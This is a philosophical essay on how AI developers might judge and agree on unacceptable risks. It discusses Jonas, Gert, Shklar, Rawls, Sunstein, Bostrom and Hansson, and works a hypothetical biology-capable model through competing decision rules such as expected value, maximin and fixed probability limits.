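People can imagine almost any technology causing a disaster, so a rule that favours the bad prognosis seems to forbid almost everything. Jonas's partial answer was that the rule protects the existence and essence of humanity, not every interest that a new product might harm, and he did not object to what he called "guarded progress". In *La sabiduría del temor*, Coronel Tarancón (2023) adds that Jonas relied on science to separate real fears from paranoid ones, and compares the position to that of a patient with gangrene. Fear of losing the leg justifies amputating the foot if the doctor is right that nothing else will save the leg, but if the doctor is lying, the patient loses a foot for nothing.

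The argument then depends on how good the prognosis is, and Jonas set a low standard for it. He said that knowing what is merely possible is enough for discovering moral principles. That is plausible, since readers can learn what they value from *Brave New World* even if the future it describes is unlikely. But a scenario that serves this purpose may still be a poor reason to ban a particular machine.

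Jonas made the difficulty worse by treating the loss of humanity as infinite, so that no finite gain could justify risking it. In terms of expected loss,

probability × infinite loss = infinite expected loss, for any probability above zero

The rule then treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction the same as a one-in-a-trillion chance, and forbids both. It also forbids doing nothing, if that carries even a tiny chance of extinction. To be usable, the rule needs a minimum level of evidence or probability, which formal versions of the precautionary principle try to supply.

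Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, accepts the rule without any such minimum and applies it to AI. The paper defends Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote in *Time* in 2023 that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres. Henriques claims no technical competence to defend the prediction, but argues that the mere possibility of extinction is enough to justify a pause. Henriques reasons that if the critics of AI are right and development continues, everyone dies, whereas if the enthusiasts are right and development stops, the world has only paused its technology and the competition for profit.

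This comparison leaves out the ways a pause could be catastrophic. Millions could die in a pandemic that AI might have helped to stop. Amodei similarly opposes a halt because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The moratorium could also start a nuclear war if it led to an air strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. Jonas's ban would then apply to both courses of action, so it could not be used to choose between them.

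Henriques could reply that a pause, unlike extinction, is reversible. That is a good reason to prefer a pause when the other dangers are small or reversible. When they are large and irreversible, people have to compare how likely the various catastrophes are, which the appeal to mere possibility was supposed to make unnecessary. Yudkowsky's own argument does not have this weakness, because he says that extinction is the most likely result. But it needs the technical defence that Henriques does not offer.

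Jonas admitted that his rule of giving priority to the bad prognosis was one-sided. At the end of the book he cites Aristotle's advice to lean away from whichever fault one is more prone to. He thought hope and daring should lead at some times, but not in his own. On this reading, the rule corrects for recklessness, so the case for it is weaker where people already exaggerate the danger.

It is also hard to learn from experience which warnings were justified. As Dinneen reports, Jonas said that people make prophecies of doom in order to prevent the doom, so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists later because things "did not turn out so bad after all." He was right that a warning can turn out false because people heeded it. But no disaster follows a baseless warning either, so outsiders cannot tell the two apart by the outcome alone and have to look at the evidence the alarmists had at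 the time.

### Accepting the ban without the metaphysics

Jonas did not think logic alone could show that humanity must continue. In the book he first asks readers to accept this as an axiom, and only later presents his theory of purposes in nature. Someone who believes nature contains no values, or that no duty follows from a fact, can reject the theory. Jonas called such beliefs dogmas that modern philosophers had accepted without good reason. That puts some pressure on his opponents to defend them, but does not show that they are false.

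Jonas seems to have known that he was asking readers to accept a lot. In an endnote he described his claim that purpose is better than purposelessness as "somewhat of an argumentum ad hominem", because it exploits a preference people already have. Dinneen does not think he was confessing to a fallacy, because in an older sense an *ad hominem* argument is one that a speaker fits to the audience's beliefs. Henriques makes a similar appeal, pointing out that anyone who has looked after a child already cares about the next generation. This is true of most people, though it's less clear that their concern extends to people living ten thousand years from now.

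Developers can adopt Jonas's ban on risking human extinction as a shared standard without accepting his reasons for it. One may accept it on religious grounds, another because she wants future people to be happy, and a third for his daughter's sake. This makes agreement easier but changes what they are agreeing to. Jonas's ban is absolute, whereas someone who values survival for the sake of happiness could accept a very small risk of extinction in return for a very large benefit without contradicting themselves.

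"Essence" is harder to use as a shared standard than "existence". In his 1972 lecture, Jonas worried about extending life, controlling behaviour with drugs and brain implants, and genetically redesigning human beings. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to enhance human beings, see some of these as improvements, and Franzini Tibaldeo notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has criticised Jonas as a conservative thinker. Developers on both sides of that dispute could agree not to risk extinction, but they would probably not agree on which changes to human beings would destroy something essential.

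### Experts, tyranny and useful lies

Jonas doubted that democracies could protect future people. Elected governments answer to present interests and, as he said in 1972, "the non-existent has no lobby". In the book he considered whether a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" might impose the necessary sacrifices better than a liberal democracy. He also asked whether leaders might have to deceive the public for its own good, as the rulers in Plato's *Republic* do with their "noble lie". The historian Richard Wolin accused him of flirting with "educational dictatorship".

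His defenders say he was issuing a warning. Dinneen reads the tyranny as an exercise in the heuristics of fear, meant to frighten readers into restraining themselves while they still have a choice. Dinneen points out that Jonas hoped the grim truth might inspire the many as well as the few. Franzini Tibaldeo likewise thinks Jonas mentioned tyranny only to say that it must be avoided. This reading fits parts of the book but is hard to reconcile with the memoirs. In a passage from them that Ferguson quotes, Jonas repeats that survival will require limits on freedom and stands by the view that democracy and individualism are not the forms of life best suited to the challenges ahead.

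The charge of authoritarianism is therefore fair to Jonas, but none of the seven steps is about who should govern. They do make the public dependent on forecasts that few people can check, which gives the forecasters power. This is a particular concern in AI because many of the best-informed forecasters work for the companies whose conduct is in question. A useful lie would also undermine a standard based on rational fear. The people it deceived might fear rationally, given their evidence, but their fear would not be fitting. Once they found out, they would have reason to distrust true warnings.

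Kritski and Almeida reach the opposite political conclusion to Jonas's. They want fear of autonomous weapons to start a democratic debate, and they argue that governments, armed forces and technology companies should not settle the rules without civil society. They worry that weapons may select and attack targets too quickly for people to supervise them, which could lead to accidents and unintended escalation. They set aside the idea of machines deciding to exterminate humanity. They cite as precedents nuclear arms control, for which fear of catastrophe helped win public support, and the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

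This application uses Jonas's heuristics of fear without needing his metaphysics. His ban does not support it in most cases, because a weapon that kills the wrong people does terrible harm without risking humanity's existence. Kritski and Almeida would need a further argument to show which of these harms are unacceptable. Fear also does not always favour restraint. Kritski and Almeida report that Washington and Beijing each worry that slowing down would give the other an advantage, and this fear makes both hurry.

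### One developer or all of humanity

Jonas condensed his ethics into a new imperative. One version reads, "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He said plainly that it addresses public policy rather than private conduct. He was concerned with the combined effect of what everyone does, "not the individual doer or deed". Read literally, his imperative offers little guidance to an engineer deciding whether to work on a new model.

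Jonas excluded private conduct because its effects do not reach far enough. One person who drives to work cannot exhaust the planet. But a few executives who decide whether to train a far more capable AI system may have an effect on the scale that Jonas reserved for whole societies, and if so, his reason for exempting individuals does not apply to them. Jonas also tied duty to power. Kant is known for the idea that people can do something because they ought to. Coronel Tarancón quotes Jonas's reversal of this idea, that people ought to act because they can, since their enormous power is already at work. Ferguson says Jonas left open who should fear and how much. Tying duty to power suggests that a chief executive would have to do more than an engineer, and an engineer more than a member of the public.

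Jonas's argument applies to an ordinary engineer, but it requires less of her. She can find out what her work may lead to, picture the harm in detail and tell the people who make the decisions. She can do all of this alone, and Jonas said that ignorance no longer provides an alibi. It is much less clear that he gives her a reason to resign or refuse a task. His imperative judges actions by their effects, and if a colleague would immediately take her place, her refusal may not change the risk to humanity. It could make a difference if enough other developers refused too, but she cannot learn from the imperative whether they will.

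## Building a common norm from harms everyone wants to avoid

An engineer who wants her competitors to refuse reckless risks too needs a reason that they can accept, and few of them will share Jonas's theory of purposes in nature. A simpler argument begins with what people already want to avoid:

1. Nearly everyone is averse to certain harms, such as death and severe pain.
2. Each person wants other people not to impose these harms on them.
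3. So everyone has reason to accept a rule against imposing them.

The first premise is a factual claim that surveys can test, and the second is true of almost anyone who has the aversion. But the conclusion does not quite follow. Someone who only wants to avoid harm would do best under a rule that bound everyone else and left her free. The argument needs the further premise that nobody else would accept a rule that exempted her.

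Suppose five companies each run an independent 1 percent risk per year of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, their own staff included. The combined risk is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 percent

If one company stops alone, its staff still face a risk of about 3.9 percent. If the other four stop and it carries on, its staff face a risk of 1 percent and it keeps its profits. It might therefore like a rule that binds only its competitors, but they would reject that. The best rule it can get is therefore one that stops all five and removes the risk. This gives each company a reason to accept the rule, but does not guarantee that any of them will obey it.

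### Gert's rules for fallible people

Bernard Gert, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, developed the argument into a complete moral system. He called an action irrational if it harms the person who does it, or raises their risk of harm, without an adequate reason. Burning your hand on a whim is irrational by this definition, but accepting the pain of chemotherapy as a patient is not. Gert counted death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure as harms.

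The teaching notes *Bernard Gert, Common Morality Part II, The Moral Theory* describe the next step as putting on "the blindfold of justice", which means that people trying to agree on a moral system may use only beliefs that all moral agents share. They know that anyone can harm anyone else, that nobody wants to suffer harm, and that everyone makes mistakes. They cannot appeal to a religion, or to being stronger or cleverer than their neighbours, so none of them has grounds for claiming an exemption, which is the premise the simple argument lacked.

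In *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory*, Gert (2011) argued that such people would all forbid one another to cause these harms or significantly increase their risk. Five of his ten rules forbid killing, causing pain, disabling, and depriving people of freedom or pleasure. The other five forbid deceiving, cheating, breaking promises, disobeying the law, and neglecting one's duty, because these make harm more likely.

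Gert thought that morality encourages people to prevent harm but does not generally require it. Someone who had to prevent every harm she could would have no freedom to pursue her own plans. He called what morality requires "rules" and what it encourages "ideals". According to a review of his book *Common Morality*, breaking a rule makes a person liable to punishment, but failing to follow an ideal does not. On this view, a company breaks a rule if it releases a model likely to help someone start a pandemic, but not if it never researches defences against pandemics.

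A common defence of building dangerous AI is that a careful company should take some risks to prevent a careless one from taking worse ones. In Gert's terms, the careful company breaks a rule to pursue an ideal. This may be justified, but only if it passes a two-step test. First, the company must describe its action using only morally relevant features, such as the likely harms, the alternatives, and the wishes of the people at risk. Then it must compare what would happen if everyone knew that this kind of violation was allowed with what would happen if everyone knew it was not.

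If everyone knew that a company is allowed to run a serious risk of catastrophe whenever it believes it is more careful than its competitors, almost every company would think it qualified. A company could make a stronger case by narrowing the exception, for instance to cases in which outsiders have confirmed that it is more careful. Gert's test does not rule out greater care as a defence, but under the test a company's own judgment that it is more careful is a poor basis for that defence.

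### Where rational people still disagree

Gert expected rational, impartial and well-informed people to agree on most moral questions but still disagree about some important ones, such as abortion. He thought most moral disagreement is about facts. He also noted that people with the same information may disagree whenever they have to predict the future, and assessing the worst dangers of AI is largely a matter of prediction.

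Even people who agree on all the facts can disagree about whom the rules protect. Gert's examples are animals and human fetuses. For AI developers, the doubtful cases include people born centuries from now and perhaps AI systems themselves. People also rank harms differently. Someone who cared only about pain would still have to weigh the intense pain of a few against the milder pain of many. A developer may have to weigh deaths from a possible accident against deaths from a disease that a delayed model might have helped cure.

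The rules need interpreting. Gert asked whether colouring one's hair counts as deception, and whether a doctor kills a competent patient by removing the ventilator at the patient's request. It is similarly unclear whether a company that publishes a model causes the harm when a stranger uses the model in an attack.

The last source of disagreement is people's views of human nature and society, which affect their guesses about what would happen if everyone knew that an act was allowed. One person may think it harmless to let people lie to spare one another's feelings, while another expects it to destroy trust. The test for the careful company depends on such a guess, because someone who trusts executives to judge themselves honestly will see less harm in letting them do so.

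Gert thought morality was still useful despite these disagreements. He had learned from decades on a hospital ethics committee that discussions go better when members accept that a hard case can have more than one acceptable answer. Common morality still rules out many answers, but Gert conceded that most of the cases in which it gives a single answer are "not interesting". No developer needs a moral theory to know that selling a bioweapon is wrong, and the cases that divide the industry are much harder.

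### Shklar's greatest evil

In her 1989 essay "The Liberalism of Fear", Judith Shklar, a political theorist who had escaped the Nazis, built a theory of politics on avoiding evil. She started from a *summum malum*, or greatest evil, which for her was cruelty and the fear it inspires, whereas many philosophers start from an ideal of the good society. Kaufmann's *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar* quotes her description of this evil as one "which all of us know and would avoid if only we could".

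*Complacent and Conservative?* (Hall, 2023) reconstructs how Shklar reached her political conclusions. She reasoned that every government has the power to hurt people, that some officials will abuse it, and that the poor and weak usually suffer most. Because citizens cannot rely on their rulers' good character, they should divide power among many institutions, hold officials to known legal procedures, and form associations that can resist them. She allowed cruelty only where it prevents greater cruelty.

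Gert's rules bind everyone alike, but Shklar was concerned above all with people who have power over others. *Putting Public Cruelty First* (Invernizzi, 2026) treats this inequality between the weak and the powerful as central to Shklar's thought. The inequality is relevant to AI because a few companies may be able to endanger billions of people. But Shklar defined cruelty as deliberate, and developers who cause an accident do not mean to hurt anyone. They could adopt her distrust of powerful people's good intentions, but they would need to treat something other than cruelty as the greatest evil.

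People might also disagree about which harm is worst. Shklar (1982), in *Putting Cruelty First*, recalled a gentle Catholic friend who asked her, "Why must you liberals bring everything down to cruelty?" He thought cruelty a dreadful vice, but for a believer the worst sin is pride, because it rejects God. Shklar concluded that people who broadly agree about right and wrong can still "differ enormously" in how they rank the vices. The simple argument for a common norm shows only that people dislike certain harms. To call a risk unacceptable, developers would also have to agree on how the harm ranks against others.

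In *On Negative Politics*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer raised a further problem by asking what people are protecting when they defend themselves against a common evil. If they cared only about staying alive, surrendering or hiding might be safest. He compared them to the people of a walled city. The attackers are all much alike, but the people inside have different religions, families and property, and they are defending all of these. Walzer thought people should often help defend a way of life they dislike against violent tyrants. But he denied that this could be the whole of politics, because "we must address the uses of power as well as its dangers".

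Shklar's own examples show that people who hate the same evil can still disagree about other things. She took Montaigne and Montesquieu as the great haters of cruelty. Montaigne was horrified that the Spaniards had wrecked a beautiful country for "a traffic in pearls and pepper", while Montesquieu hoped that commerce would bring peace. Likewise, developers who all fear losing control of AI may differ in what they want to protect, whether democracy, their country's lead or their own company. They can all condemn an obvious danger, but they will disagree about how much to give up to avoid an uncertain one.

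### Agreeing without the same reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) that citizens with incompatible religions and philosophies could share principles of justice because each could support them from within their own view. In his main example, one citizen supports basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration, another because she accepts the moral philosophy of Kant or Mill, and a third because he thinks the political values involved are important enough by themselves.

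Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it is useful. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy, so each would tolerate the other only until it was strong enough to stop. In an overlapping consensus, people would keep supporting the principle even if their own side became dominant. Rawls thought that self-interest alone, including the fear of death to which Hobbes appealed, could not secure that support.

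By this test, the five companies have only a truce. Each accepted the rule because it could not get a better one, and a company that pulled far ahead might abandon it. In an overlapping consensus, each company would think it wrong to endanger the public whatever its position in the market. Rawls devised the idea for the basic institutions of a democracy, so it may not fit an industry. But it is still useful to ask, about any pledge, what a company would do if it had a commanding lead.

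Rawls added that people who share a principle must also share rules for assessing the evidence that someone has met it, and he called an agreement without such rules "worthless". He suggested relying on common sense and uncontroversial science, but much of the evidence about future AI is controversial. Developers would therefore have to agree on which tests count before they could judge whether anyone had met a shared principle.

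In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Cass Sunstein (1994) was more interested in people who can agree on particular cases despite disagreeing about abstract principles. Rawls was interested in the reverse. For example, people can support the same law protecting an endangered species because they value the species for its own sake, because it keeps an ecosystem stable, or because it might yield a medicine. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement, because people agree on the result and a modest reason for it without settling the deeper theory.

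His best example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. They could not agree on how much punishment each crime deserved, and they had no evidence that small differences in sentences affected crime rates. So they based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

An agreement can be incomplete in the opposite way, when people accept a principle but disagree about what it implies. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people still disagree about abortion. "Nobody should risk human extinction" is an agreement of this sort, and whoever applies it has to decide most of what it forbids. Developers would follow Sunstein's advice to judges more closely if they agreed not to release any model that gives testers working instructions for making a listed virus. One developer might support that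 rule out of concern for human rights and another out of fear of lawsuits.

AI developers, however, have few precedents, whereas the commission could consult a long record of sentences. The average past practice of AI companies may also be what a new rule needs to correct. Sunstein himself warned that the commission could have copied ignorance or prejudice from the judges whose sentences it averaged.

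### Why experts signed the pause letter

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 50,000 people signed it in under two months. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories.

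Hardly any of them expected a pause. Most did not share the letter's apocalyptic vision, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Some hoped to give companies an excuse for caution, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, explained that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

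The signatories' fears also differed. James Koppel, a software specialist, worried most about human extinction. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, complained of "bad engineering" and the treatment of low-paid content moderators. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, feared for people's jobs. All the signatories thought that AI development was moving too fast and needed some regulation, but they disagreed about how much. Koppel opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4, while Perilli did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing.

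This is evidence that people can endorse one measure for different reasons, as Sunstein would expect. It gives less support to the simple argument from harms that everyone fears, because the signatories feared different harms. The evidence is also weak, because the paper was coursework, the sample was small, and the students approached people who had already signed. Signing required little of people, and almost nobody expected a pause, so the signatures do not show that people would have obeyed one.

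### From an aversion to a duty

A shared wish to avoid a harm does not show that other people have a duty not to cause it. Café owners, for example, do not want competitors to open across the street, but nobody has a duty to stay away.

Gert could answer that impartial people would reject a rule against competition because it would take away too much freedom, whereas most people give up very little under a rule against killing. The argument therefore depends on how much people lose under a rule as well as on how much they dislike the harm. People might lose a great deal under limits on AI development, for instance if the limits delayed a cure, and impartial people could disagree about whether to accept that loss.

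A ruthless executive might also refuse to be impartial. Gert's argument is about what he would accept if he wanted terms that everyone could agree on, and he may not want them. Other people still have good reason to hold him to the rule for their own protection, but they would not have shown that he has contradicted himself.

Agreement about harms also leaves open which risks of harm are acceptable. Almost everyone wants to avoid dying in a car crash but accepts that other people drive. Gert's rules forbid actions that increase risk "significantly", and he thought that people with the same evidence could disagree about predictions. Two engineers may both regard an engineered pandemic as unacceptable. If one thinks that releasing a model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic and the other thinks one in ten million, the same rule could lead the first to stop and the second to go ahead.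 Koppel told Struckman and Kupiec that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity would be too much, but that limit would not settle the engineers' dispute, because both estimates are far below 1 percent.

People can also share a mistake. Shklar recounts Montesquieu's mockery of the Spanish conquerors, who could not suppose that the people they abused were men, because then they might be suspected of not being Christians. They could believe that murder was wrong and still be mistaken about whom the rule protected. This suggests that a near-universal aversion to death and pain is a fairly safe starting point, and that shared errors are more likely to concern who counts and which harms come first. A norm that AI companies wrote by themselves could easily neglect people in countries where none of them operates.

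Finally, a consensus may be too general to guide anyone's work. Hall reports that some critics accused Shklar of breaking her own restrictions whenever she made substantive proposals. For example, she argued that the American government should guarantee the chance to work for a living wage. Walzer explains that she based this on what slavery had done to the meaning of work and citizenship in America, which goes well beyond a general horror of cruelty. Developers would also have to add to a rule against causing catastrophe, because they couldn't determine how many tests to run from that rule alone.

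Gert's theory treats preventing harm as an ideal for most people but a duty for those whose roles require it, and neglecting a duty breaks a rule. A lifeguard, for example, may not ignore a drowning swimmer. If AI companies or professional bodies made safety testing part of an engineer's job, skipping the tests would be a breach even if no harm followed. They would still have to agree on what the job includes, so the disagreement would remain, but over a more practical question.

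### What authority an agreement has

If nearly all frontier developers accepted a rule against releasing models they could not reliably shut down, the rule would be part of their morality in a descriptive sense. Gert and Gert (2020) suggest one descriptive definition, on which a person's morality consists of the basic moral judgements that the person is prepared to accept. Whether a developer who rejects the rule is *mistaken* depends on what moral claims are.

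Moral realists believe in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. On their view, agreement cannot make a rule right, and a lone dissenter could be correct. But agreement can be evidence that a rule is right, because people who think carefully and separately are less likely to make the same mistake.

Constructivists hold that moral norms are correct because people would accept them under suitable conditions, for instance if they were informed and impartial. Gert's argument resembles this view. Agreement has more authority on this view, but only the agreement people would reach under those conditions matters. A petition may be a poor guide to it, since developers have careers and fortunes invested in AI. A constructivist would also ask whether a farmer who will never use the technology, or a child born in 2060, could accept the rule.

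Expressivists hold that someone who calls a reckless release wrong is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than reporting a fact. On this view, a consensus is a set of matching attitudes. It proves nothing to a developer who does not share them, but those who do can use it to make plans and put pressure on everyone else. They can also point out the dissenter's factual errors and inconsistencies, such as condemning a competitor's gamble while defending the same gamble in his own company.

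Rawls thought citizens could leave this dispute alone. He proposed neither asserting nor denying any theory about the status of values, so that each person could regard the shared principles as true or simply as reasonable. That works for people who already accept a rule, but it gives them less to say to someone who refuses it. Rawls also admitted that avoiding the deeper questions entirely might be impossible.

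A public agreement also has authority because a company that publicly commits to a limit has made a promise, and Gert's rules forbid breaking promises. People can recognise this without settling the dispute. If competitors held back because they relied on the promise, they have a complaint of their own when the company breaks it, even if the limit was badly chosen. They have no such complaint against a company that never made a promise, or that worded it so loosely that nothing would count as breaking it.

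## Turning unacceptable risk into a decision rule

The promise "We will not impose unacceptable risks" is loosely worded. An unacceptable risk is one that nobody may impose, so the promise forbids nothing until someone adds a rule for telling which risks are unacceptable. Philosophers and regulators have proposed several such rules, but the rules conflict in exactly the cases that developers disagree about.

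### One release under several rules

Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at biology. It can release the model now or spend a year improving the safeguards. Releasing it now would save 200,000 lives by speeding up medical research. It would also create a probability *p* that terrorists use the model to start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Assume for simplicity that the extra year would remove this danger. Three developers have read the same test results. Ruth puts *p* at 0.1 percent, Omar at 5 percent and Lena at 20 percent.

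Under the expected-value rule, the company weights each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best total. It should release the model now if

*p* × 10,000,000 < 200,000, which means *p* < 2 percent

Ruth expects 10,000 deaths from a pandemic, so she would release. Omar expects 500,000 and Lena expects 2 million, so they would wait. The size of the benefit matters as much as the danger. If an early release saved 2.5 million people, the break-even point would be 25 percent, so even Lena would release.

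Under maximin, the company picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Releasing could kill 10 million people and waiting would result in 200,000 deaths, so all three developers would wait, even if *p* were one in a billion. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on worst cases. One is that people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when the probabilities are known. Neither reason prevents a far-fetched scenario from reversing the decision. If someone imagines a natural pandemic that would kill 20 million people this year unless the model were available, maximin favours release.

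In a 2006 paper that Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, call seminal, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to confine maximin to the circumstances in which it is sensible. He took most of his conditions from Rawls and called the result the Rawlsian core precautionary principle. It applies when

- decision-makers have no reliable probabilities;
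- they care little about anything they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept; and
- the dangers are realistic and not merely imaginable.

Estimates that differ by a factor of 200 suggest that nobody has a reliable value for *p*. Ten million deaths are unacceptable, and terrorists might realistically misuse such a model. But most people would care about saving 200,000 lives, so Gardiner's principle does not apply and the developers cannot use it to decide. If the model's main use were writing better advertisements, all four conditions would hold and the company would have to wait. The principle is therefore most useful against dangerous products with trivial benefits, which frontier developers do not think they are making.

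*There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's project altogether. It argues that no single formula captures precaution and that a collection of practices from navigation does better. That may be true of the concept, but Ruth, Omar and Lena would still need some way to decide.

Sunstein answered with an "anti-catastrophe principle" in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He objects to broad versions of the precautionary principle because precautions carry risks of their own. His narrower principle covers catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Regulators should guard against the worst case, but they should also weigh the expense and side effects of each precaution and look for a less burdensome one that works. The principle is helpful here mainly because it prompts the developers to look for a third option, which might be to give the model only to vetted hospitals and laboratories.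 If that saved 150,000 of the 200,000 people and kept the model away from terrorists, it would be much better than a year's delay.

### Fixed limits

A regulator can also set a maximum probability. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that an industry should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year, or any worker to more than 1 in 1,000. It regarded a risk below one in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The regulator had a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for the probability of an accident that kills 50 or more people.

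These limits conflict when applied to the biology model. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would kill about one person in 800 worldwide. Each person's chance of dying in it is about 1 in 800,000 on Ruth's estimate, 1 in 16,000 on Omar's, and 1 in 4,000 on Lena's, so only Lena's exceeds the individual limit. But all three estimates of the pandemic's probability are far above the 1-in-5,000 limit for major accidents. An individual limit does not account for how many people would die together, so it suits a factory better than a danger spread across the whole world.

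| Rule | Ruth (0.1%) | Omar (5%) | Lena (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Release | Wait | Wait |
| Maximin | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Gardiner's principle | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Sunstein's principle | Limited release | Limited release | Limited release |
| British individual limit | Release with precautions | Release with precautions | Wait |
| British major-accident limit | Wait | Wait | Wait |
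| Limit of 0.01% | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Limit of 1% | Release | Wait | Wait |
| Limit of 25% | Release | Release | Release |

If the limit is 1 percent, Omar and Lena must stop and Ruth may go ahead. If it is 0.01 percent, all three must stop, and if it is 25 percent, all three may go ahead. Their disagreement about *p* therefore affects what they may do only if the limit falls between their estimates.

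With a very strict limit, the developers could therefore stop arguing about *p*, but they would start arguing about the limit. Ruth would point out that by her estimate the company is letting 200,000 people die to avoid 10,000 expected deaths. Anyone who defends a limit of 0.01 percent against her needs a reason other than expected value, such as the irreversibility of the harm or the lack of consent from the people at risk.

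A limit must also specify whose estimate counts. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena run separate companies with equally dangerous models, and each applies a 1 percent limit to their own estimate. Only Ruth's estimate is below the limit, so she releases her model, and the least worried of the three decides how much danger everyone else faces. If they used the middle estimate instead, Ruth would have to wait too. It would also help if someone outside the companies made the estimates, because an executive whose staff report a risk of 1.2 percent has a motive to look for mistakes in their work that she would not have at 0.8 percent.

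### The harm of delay

Precaution can look cheap to people who do not count those who die while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that developing AI far more capable than humans is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom assumes that the average person now has 40 years left and would have 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that the AI kills everyone at once, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

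(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < about 97 percent

The 97 percent depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If successful AI gave people only 20 extra years, the same calculation would make the highest acceptable risk about 33 percent. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, whereas most people who favour precaution want to launch later. When Bostrom allows for delay, the best wait is usually a few years at most, although it is longer if the danger starts very high and safety research is slow. In many of these models, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. Bostrom's work is therefore more an argument against long or badly run pauses than against precaution, and the company's year of extra safeguards is within the range it supports.

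The calculation also covers only people who are already alive. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. One is the loss of every future generation, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that counting future people could in theory justify very long delays. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* looks for the best gamble for humanity and concludes that risks of a few percent could be rational. It also warns that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks, which is a reason not to leave the decision to executives who want to live for centuries.

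Judging risks by average life expectancy has a further problem. The formula that permits a 96 percent chance of killing everyone also permits a plan that is certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, since the average is still 56 years. Hardly anyone would call that plan acceptable. Life expectancy alone therefore cannot settle which risks a company may impose, although Bostrom may still be right about the harm of delay.

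The objection about delay is strongest against plain maximin. It is weaker against Gardiner's principle, which does not apply when people would lose something important by waiting, and against Sunstein's, which requires regulators to count that loss.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Expected value has the opposite problem when the possible harm is vast. Suppose extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction then amounts to

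10⁻¹² × 10¹⁶ = 10,000 expected lives lost

A developer who followed the rule would let 9,000 people die to remove that chance. Decisions under the rule would depend entirely on tiny probabilities that no one can check.

Developers could ignore probabilities below some minimum, but they would have to apply the minimum to the total risk from a company or an industry. If they applied it to one release at a time, 10,000 releases with a one-in-a-million risk each could all fall below it, even though their combined risk is about 1 percent.

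Another reply is to require a mechanism. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version of the principle that restricts an activity only if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe. This condition covers terrorists using a biology model, but not a chatbot somehow angering a distant civilisation. It excludes most invented dangers, but also any real danger whose mechanism scientists have not yet found.

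The objection is weaker for AI than it first seems. Even Ruth, the least worried of the three developers, puts the danger at one in a thousand, and people insure their houses against less likely fires. The objection is a good reason to avoid resting the case for restraint on a mere possibility, which is what Henriques does, but a company whose own staff consider the danger substantial cannot rely on it.

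### Risk without consent

All of these rules except the British limit for individuals treat losses and gains as if they all fell on one person. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks this is a mistake. The fact that a person may run a risk for her own benefit doesn't mean someone else may impose it on her because a third person would benefit even more. Hansson starts from a right not to be put in danger by others. If the right were absolute, nobody could drive, and if every exposure required consent, each person could veto almost everything. In 2003 he therefore proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's own advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly everyone benefits from roads.

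The biology model shows how this rule differs from expected value. The model would save 200,000 people, or one in 40,000 worldwide. By Ruth's estimate, the pandemic threatens one person in 800,000, so the average person gains. But if the new treatments reach only rich countries, a villager elsewhere bears the risk without the benefit, so Ruth is not permitted to release the model even though its expected value is positive. She would first have to change the terms, for instance by making the treatments available where the villager lives. Omar's estimate of the danger is high enough that even the average person loses.

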